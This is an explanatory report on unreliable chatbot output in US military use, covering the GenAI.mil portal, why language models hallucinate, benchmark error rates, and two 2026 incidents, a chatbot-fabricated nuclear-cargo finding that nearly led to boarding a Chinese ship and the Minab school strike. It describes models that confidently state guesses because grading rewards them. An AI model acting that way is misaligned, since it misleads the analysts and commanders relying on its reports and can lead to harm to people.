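# Unreliable chatbot outputs in US military decision support, and congressional oversight of them

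## What military chatbots are and how they came into use

The United States military uses commercial chatbots for paperwork, intelligence analysis and planning. A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The military's versions are adapted from public products, mainly Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Most personnel access them through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Defense Department opened in December 2025 to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks as well. Chatbots sometimes give false or erratic answers, and members of Congress have pressed the department to explain how it uses and tests them.

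The Department of Defense also calls itself the Department of War. An executive order of September 2025 made that name a "secondary" designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Only Congress can change the department's legal name. "Pentagon", the name of the headquarters building, refers to the department under either name.

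### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. They give it a stretch of text, have it calculate what is likely to come next, and adjust the numbers slightly so that it would give the actual continuation a higher probability. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. They then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to a question with an answer rather than, for example, a list of similar questions.

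The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given everything in the conversation so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. For a conversation c, the probability of an answer made of the tokens x₁, x₂ … xₙ is therefore a product:

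P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If a supply clerk types "The convoy needs more", a model might give "fuel" a probability of 0.5, "time" 0.2 and "water" 0.1. The sentence will most often continue with "fuel", but occasionally with "water", and every later token will then follow from that word. This is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. The probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which, given the training text and the conversation, and don't measure how much fuel the convoy has. Many newer models generate a long passage of reasoning before the answer, which often improves it, but they generate the reasoning by the same procedure.

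A model with nothing attached to it has only its training and the conversation to go on. It has no access to yesterday's orders or to a regulation that changed last week. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation: a search program looks through a set of documents, copies the passages that seem relevant into the conversation, and the model generates an answer from the longer text. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, has been connecting Gemini in this way to a library of more than 50,000 defense policy documents. (By November 2026 the office had a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.)

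Retrieval helps only to the extent that the documents are sound and the search finds the right ones. Earlier military chatbots relied on document sets that units put together for their own purposes. When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War said in a release that checking Gemini's output against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning false statements presented as fact. An anonymous defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* objected to much the same feature. The official said that the tool drew by default on stored web pages, which was "catastrophic for accuracy", and that few users would know they could turn this off. Both accounts can be right, because a web search can supply a current fact that the model lacked but can also bring an unreliable page into an answer about doctrine. Google reportedly marks the retrieved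 passages, so a careful user can at least check them.

Developers can also connect a model to software that takes actions, such as running a search, filling in a form or sending a message. The industry calls this arrangement an agent. The model writes a command as text, a second program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent can take several steps based on a false premise before anyone checks, whereas a false statement in a chat window has no effect until someone reads and believes it.

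### Three kinds of use

Decision support software informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. It is much older than chatbots and need not involve AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed AI decision support systems for commanders and distinguished forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people. A program can calculate where a shell will land, but no amount of data can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next. CSET also warned that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse, and general-purpose chatbots are among the most flexible kinds of software.

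Military uses of chatbots differ most in how much harm a mistake can do. Office work is the most common use. Personnel told DefenseScoop that they used GenAI.mil for award packages, emails, memorandums and performance reviews. An error in these documents usually causes embarrassment or wasted time, and the person who asked for the text often knows enough to spot it.

**Intelligence analysis** means summarizing reports, combining them and drawing conclusions about an adversary. A mistake at this stage can spread further, because people who never see the original reports base their own conclusions on the analyst's summary.

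**Planning and targeting** are the uses with the most serious consequences. Planning covers where forces go, what they carry and what they do if the plan fails. Targeting is the choice of what to strike. The extent to which language models are already used in targeting is not public. In a July 6 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon uses AI "as part of target selection at any stage" and how it validates the AI's output. The CDAO has published a plan to deploy "initial targeting agents" with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for operations in Asia and the Pacific, within the first year of a project called Agent Network.

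These uses are hard to separate in practice. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop about using the chatbot to help draft whole standard operating procedures for a company, and a reservist had used it for 60-day training plans. Others wondered whether it should fill in the risk assessment for a rifle range or analyze the weather before a drone flight. Errors in this seemingly routine paperwork can get people hurt.

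### From trial chatbots to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon began with small, scattered trials. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's public release, it set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to study the potential uses and risks of generative AI. Meanwhile, the military services adopted their own chatbots, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, under policies that varied by service. The task force was winding down by the end of 2024.

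DefenseScoop reported that in summer 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a contract with a ceiling of $200 million, for access to their most advanced models and for work on agents. That August, the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, who acts as the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Gemini as its only model. Staff logging on that morning saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official recalled colleagues wondering whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth told the whole force to make the tool part of its routine immediately. According to the launch release, free training was available to all employees, but several users told DefenseScoop in the following week that they had received none. One of them, a senior enlisted leader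 in an Air Force unit, decided not to use the tool until there were clearer rules.

A month later Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* described. Two concern office systems: GenAI.mil itself and a program to build agents for administrative work. Two fall under intelligence, including one meant to turn findings about foreign weapons into new American capabilities "in hours not years". The other three concern fighting. One covers simulation, another covers new tactics for AI-enabled forces, and the third, Agent Network, is described as covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Hegseth also wrote that GenAI.mil's models would in time be available "at all classification levels".

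Adding models to the portal took longer than the announcements suggested. The Pentagon signed an agreement for Grok in December 2025 and announced a partnership for ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, but neither went live until August 31. An OpenAI official had expected a launch in early July. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official described preparing a model for the portal as "arduous", with one agency building a separate computing environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the portal, but a dispute over contract limits ended the plan.

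The reported number of users has climbed steadily. The Pentagon reported more than one million unique users in February, in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, then 1.3 million on May 1 and, in a Department of War release, 1.7 million on August 31. These totals include anyone who has tried the portal, so they don't measure regular use. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). On September 22, his deputy, James Mazol, said that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million users seemed to use it nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Mazol's estimate is more believable than Michael's because it separates habitual users from people who have merely logged in. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a weekly number in *GenAI.mil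 saw more than 2 million users in one week* that was higher than Mazol's total for the portal's whole life, so the officials must have been counting different things or one of them was wrong.

Usage figures also don't measure what people do with the answers. Warren complained in the July letter that the Pentagon had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success.

### Classified networks and Impact Levels

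The Pentagon assigns cloud systems Impact Levels based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5, the highest for unclassified data, covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but unclassified material that needs specific safeguards (Oliverio, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

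Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all run on GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5. Office work is therefore done mostly there, along with some planning. A Department of War release lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for the military version of ChatGPT. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used for combat. Intelligence analysis and operational planning that draw on secret sources have to be done on higher-level networks. Impact Levels concern the sensitivity of the data a system handles. A flawed risk assessment for a rifle range is just as dangerous if it is unclassified, and approval at a given level does not establish that a model's answers are correct.

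The language model Claude was already available on classified networks before the Pentagon's announcement. Personnel could use it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders direct forces. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), but that figure counts everyone who uses the system, not just those who consult a chatbot in it.

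On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for Levels 6 and 7. Four develop models: Google, OpenAI, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, and Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services mainly supply computing. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists purposes that include helping personnel combine data and "augment warfighter decision-making", a form of decision support. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense noted that some contracts were still unfinished and that the Pentagon did not give dates or payments.

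Deployment has been gradual. In September Mazol said the Pentagon was still "going to" spread the most advanced models to the secret and top secret networks, and to the closely restricted programs beyond them. That month it was also preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and it had begun to deploy models tuned for military use. Findings about how one company's model behaves on these networks may not apply to its replacement.

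### Who in Congress oversees the Pentagon

Three pairs of committees, each with one in the House and one in the Senate, do most of the oversight. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, and can use it to restrict programs or require reports on them. The appropriations committees decide how much money the Pentagon gets and can attach conditions to it. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, several of which, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon. Different committees may therefore oversee a chatbot for travel forms and one for analyzing intercepted messages, even if both use the same model, and much of what Congress learns about the second will stay classified. Individual members can also write to the secretary, as Warren did, but the secretary does not have to answer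 a letter from one senator.

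## Why language models produce confident false statements

Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, read just like true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

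The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors to two stages of a model's development. Initial training leaves gaps in the model's knowledge of facts that rarely appear in the training text. Later tuning and testing favor giving an answer over admitting ignorance. Chatbots that consult documents, as the military's increasingly do, can also misreport accurate documents.

### Facts too rare to learn

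Initial training fits a model to patterns in text. Spelling follows patterns, so models seldom misspell words, but one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. Einstein's birthday appears so often in the training text that models almost always get it right, but a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The model has still learned from other examples that a date belongs in that place, so it produces one.

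Many questions from a military staff are about details that almost never appear in public text, such as which part is on order for a particular tank, even though public text has a great deal about how tanks work.

Kalai and colleagues quantify the problem by comparing generation with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a test that mixes true statements and randomly chosen plausible falsehoods in equal shares. A language model can do the sorting: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, and as false otherwise. The cutoff is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The authors prove that

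error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real text.

The proof covers both ways the sorter can fail, by accepting falsehoods and by rejecting true statements. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so if the sorter accepts 10% of all falsehoods, the model must generate those falsehoods at least 10% of the time. If the sorter rejects 10% of true text, then about 10% of the model's own output must fall below the cutoff, give or take δ. True statements below the cutoff can make up at most V/E of all the model's output, because there are only V true statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be false. Adding the false output from the two cases gives the bound, and the 2 appears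 because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. If a model sorts true dates from false ones no better than a coin toss for some group of people, its sorting error is near 50%. It will then state a wrong date for nearly all of those people, provided δ is small.

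Ordinary training keeps δ small. δ is the difference between the share of real text above the cutoff and the share of the model's own output above it. If the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's training score, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. The training that makes a model good at imitating text therefore also makes it produce errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

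The paper also gives a version for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is based on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much has not appeared at all. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, but with a billion training examples, the two that don't involve δ are only about half a percentage point each.

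Some errors have causes other than rarity. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, although counting them required no outside knowledge. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that generates reasoning before its answer, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat errors common in their training text and do worse on questions unlike those they trained on.

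Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. If that is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors rather than eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Both positions can be right if an honest refusal counts as a failure in the proof but not in the counterexample. A refusal usually shouldn't count as a failure for military users, because they can look elsewhere for an answer.

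### Tests that reward guessing

Developers tune a model after its initial training and compare it with rivals on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give credit for a correct answer but none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and developers who select for high scores will tend to choose the model that guesses.

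Human ratings used in training also encourage confident false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. An analyst who asks a leading question may therefore get support for a mistaken theory instead of a correction.

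The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to change the scoring. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it pays to give it. At 90% the expected score is exactly zero. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to decline, whereas under ordinary grading the same answer would be worth 0.8.

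Setting the confidence threshold t at 0.9 treats a false answer as nine times as bad as a true answer is good. That may be too strict for a first draft of an award citation and too lax for a list of targets. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that matching penalties to real harm is impractical, because the harm depends on the task and the user. It suggests stating a few fixed thresholds in the instructions instead, as some school exams do.

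The proof that ordinary grading favors guessing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's error rate comes from grading. A developer could in principle accept lower scores and tune a model to decline to answer more often. Some apparently have, judging by how widely current models differ.

### Errors in combining documents

Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned, but it does not guarantee that the answer will match the retrieved passages. The model's probabilities depend on its earlier training as well as on those passages.

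The search may return last year's version of a regulation, or a report on a different unit with a similar name. If the passages leave a gap, the model may fill it with something typical. It may also wrongly attach a date from one report to a ship from another, or drop a qualification, turning "may have moved" into "moved". These errors are harder to notice than an invented birthday because a reader who opens the source documents will find that they are real and relevant.

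### Measured rates

Published "hallucination rates" range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because the tests count different things.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of what models can answer without looking anything up, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer and loses nothing for declining, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared in November 2025. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by early December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised version that left out questions that had become too easy. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered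 about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

That is rapid progress, but the models look worse on the company's separate "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate is a sign of restraint but weak evidence of knowledge, since a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest, 8%. The Gemini result is encouraging for GenAI.mil, which offers Gemini, though the test has no military section and the portal's version and settings may differ.

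Models that know more sometimes also guess more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, up from 63.6%. The net score did not change. Anthropic described the same pattern in its system card (the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with it) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

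Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. The AA-Omniscience score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. With t = 0.9 and a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score roughly 79 − 12 × 9 = −29, worse than the zero for declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model might decline more often if told about the higher penalty. Still, the top-ranked model on a reliability test is not necessarily the right one for work in which errors do serious harm.

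Testers usually score long answers by splitting them into separate claims and counting the share that are wrong. OpenAI's August 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that, without web search, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got about 1.1% and 1.4% of claims wrong on two sets of questions about concepts and objects, and 3.7% on a test that asks for biographies. The error rate was higher in real ChatGPT conversations with search turned on, where 4.5% of the same model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%.

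**Document summaries** need a different measure because the model is given all the facts. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the text of each article. A detection program checks the summaries for unsupported material, and the rate is the share it flags. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. A smaller and cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did best at 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer articles and for complex ones, such as technical manuals. Intelligence reports and maintenance documents are often long and complex.

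Vectara's figures depend on its own detector, and the company also sells a product for correcting hallucinations. Such detectors make mistakes, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites their limitations as the reason for building a new one that uses human-labeled examples. The pattern across articles is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The long-answer and summary figures all predate the current models, which may do better.

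One model can do well on closed questions and badly on summaries, so a single error rate is not enough to choose or approve it. Developers have begun to report these problems separately. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, for example, has separate headings for tests of factual hallucinations, false premises in questions and "input hallucinations".

### What retrieval, citations and abstention fix

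Retrieval works best at reducing errors about rare facts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5's error rate on biographies fell from 3.7% to 1.0% with web search turned on, while its rates on the other two tests, already low, fell to 0.7% and 0.8%. But the web covers public people and objects well, whereas a chatbot on a classified network depends on whatever documents its operators have loaded, and a search there can easily find nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Retrieval also doesn't correct errors in the documents themselves, including any that an adversary has planted.

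Citations let a reader check a claim against its source, if the source exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different plausible title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university. A system that cites only passages it has retrieved can prevent such inventions. The cited passage may still not support the sentence next to it, and a computer can't reliably determine whether it does. Someone has to open the document and check, which uses up some of the time the chatbot saved.

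Abstention, or declining to answer, directly prevents false statements but also withholds answers that would have been right. Monperrus, a researcher who is not a public figure, compared 29 models' answers to a request for a short biography of Monperrus. GPT-5.1 made two false claims. Qwen3, a Chinese model, replied that it knew of no widely recognized person by that name, which was true but useless to anyone who wanted the biography. Several other models made no errors.

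To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal indication that an answer is doubtful, and models do have one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that the probabilities larger models assign to their answers match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Later tuning can weaken this match. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Users can also check for doubt by asking the same question several times. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, that is a strong sign of guessing. Getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that has learned a common error will keep repeating it.

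### Small error rates in long reports and large searches

An error rate that seems low for a single claim can make errors common in whole documents. Suppose a chatbot writes a report containing 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one report in three will contain at least one false claim. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

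Errors in real reports are often related. If the model mistakes one unit for another at the start, everything it then writes about that unit may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain errors, but the faulty ones contain more. The share of reports with at least one error could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, depending on how the errors are distributed. Some errors also matter more than others. At about seven or eight claims per response, GPT-5's 4.5% error rate on real conversations would put at least one error in nearly 30% of responses if errors were independent, but OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. The reader of a particular report still doesn't know which claims are false and has to check all of them to be sure.

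Searches for something rare produce a larger distortion. Imagine that an analyst uses a chatbot to go through shipping records for a cargo that only 1 ship in 10,000 carries. The system flags 99% of the ships that carry it and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. Among a million ships, 100 carry the cargo, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 ships. The analyst receives 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are right:

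99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

The system classifies about 99% of ships correctly, but about 99% of its alerts are false because innocent ships are so much more common than the ones it is looking for. The same problem arises with any detector that looks for something this rare, whether or not it uses a language model. A chatbot makes false alerts harder to recognize because it can add a fluent explanation of why each ship is suspicious.

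Even if the system caught every ship with the cargo, only about 1% of its alerts would still be correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alerts were correct. A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share to just under 50%, but only if its errors were independent of the first system's. Asking the same model again about the same records would not meet that condition.

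## How false output gets past human review

The usual safeguard against false output is a person who reads it before anyone acts on it. That person can catch an error only by comparing the output with another source, such as the original documents or a recent photograph. In two incidents in 2026, several people had a chance to check the false information involved. In February, an American missile strike hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a military site. In the spring, a chatbot's error about a ship's cargo almost led American forces to board a Chinese vessel. The ship is the clearer example of a language model failing, because nobody has shown publicly that one chose the school.

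### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Forces prepared to board the ship, but stopped when officials found that the report was wrong and that its author had used AI.

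CNN based its account on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, quoted a defense official who said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which directs American special forces in that region, asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Retellings of CNN's story differ slightly on what the analyst gave the chatbot. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says the analyst asked it to analyze the manifest itself. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the analyst queried it with intelligence related to the manifest. That would have left more gaps for the model to fill.

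Nobody has named the model, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built by the government. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a government-built chatbot may err about as often as a commercial one, but which office should have tested it depends on which kind it was.

The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. CNN's sources said only that it misidentified the material. It may have invented the components, misread an ambiguous intercept, or attached a phrase about one cargo to another ship.

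The first and easiest chance to catch the error was for the analyst to open the intercepts and look for the passage that mentioned nuclear parts. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), the analyst did not notice that the conclusion was false. No public account explains whether the analyst looked at the underlying material and missed the problem or never looked. Even before opening any document, the analyst had reason to doubt the answer because such cargo is rare.

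The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such reports normally assume that a trained person has weighed the sources, and the polished wording gave them no reason to doubt this. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report closely, so any label on it can't have been prominent.

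The report went up the chain of command, and commanders treated it as accurate. Many people must have read it, but from the text alone they could judge only whether it was clear and plausible, and it was probably both. To find the error, someone other than the author had to go back to the intercepts. CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies share no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that different organizations use different tools and safety procedures.

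Distance may have made this worse. The analyst worked for a Pacific headquarters, while American forces in the Middle East come under Central Command. People planning a boarding there would have known little about how the analyst reached the finding.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN in which all four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said military planes were in the air.

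Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. Nobody has said publicly who they were or what prompted them to check. If a rule requires such a review before every boarding, the military has a last check that works, though it takes considerable resources. But officials may have caught the error only by luck, because one officer happened to have doubts.

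The ship sailed on, and CNN could not establish what it was carrying. The claims that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" each come from a single source. The first is easy to believe, because officials probably wouldn't have canceled an operation with aircraft already flying unless they thought the report was wrong. The second is a guess about how China would have responded. Boarding the ship on a false charge would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have required several more decisions by both governments.

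According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before but did not say how many. Without a number, nobody outside the military can tell whether reviewers usually catch such errors early or whether this one became known because it got so far.

### The strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING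 OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public knows about the causes only from officials who spoke to reporters.

Their accounts agree that the military's records were years out of date. The site had once been an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, reportedly using imagery that was seven years old.

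Satellite pictures could have shown that the building was a school. Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting. Targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the school.

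Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's AI software, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. But a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, late imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists most of these causes in the text, but its headline mentions only AI and so overstates the finding.

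Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but no public report identifies which part of Maven produced the recommendation. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier press reports that The Decoder cites, but Maven also contains other software. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, has said he believes a human made the final decision about the school. These statements and Bloomberg's report could all be true, since a commander can approve a target that software recommended.

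The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than many headlines made, which is that an AI-enabled platform relied on a wrong entry in an old database and some of its users trusted it to detect the mistake. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both the strike and the ship incident, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

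Outdated data and invented claims require different checks. If a model invents a nuclear cargo, a reviewer can open the source documents and see that they don't support the answer. Fresher data would not have stopped a model from inventing the ship's cargo. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval base, even a model that never hallucinates will pass on the error, as it would have in Minab. The output will match the database entry, so the reviewer has to compare the entry with a newer, independent source, such as a recent photograph.

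Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases. Unless a person corrects a wrong entry, it will stay there for the next user, who may be using different software.

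### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Psychologists were studying it in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's conclusion about the ship seems to have made an error of commission, and the staff who expected Maven to flag old data seem to have made one of omission.

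In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges and respond to certain events in a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The gauges showed everything they needed, but many students with the aid had stopped watching them closely.

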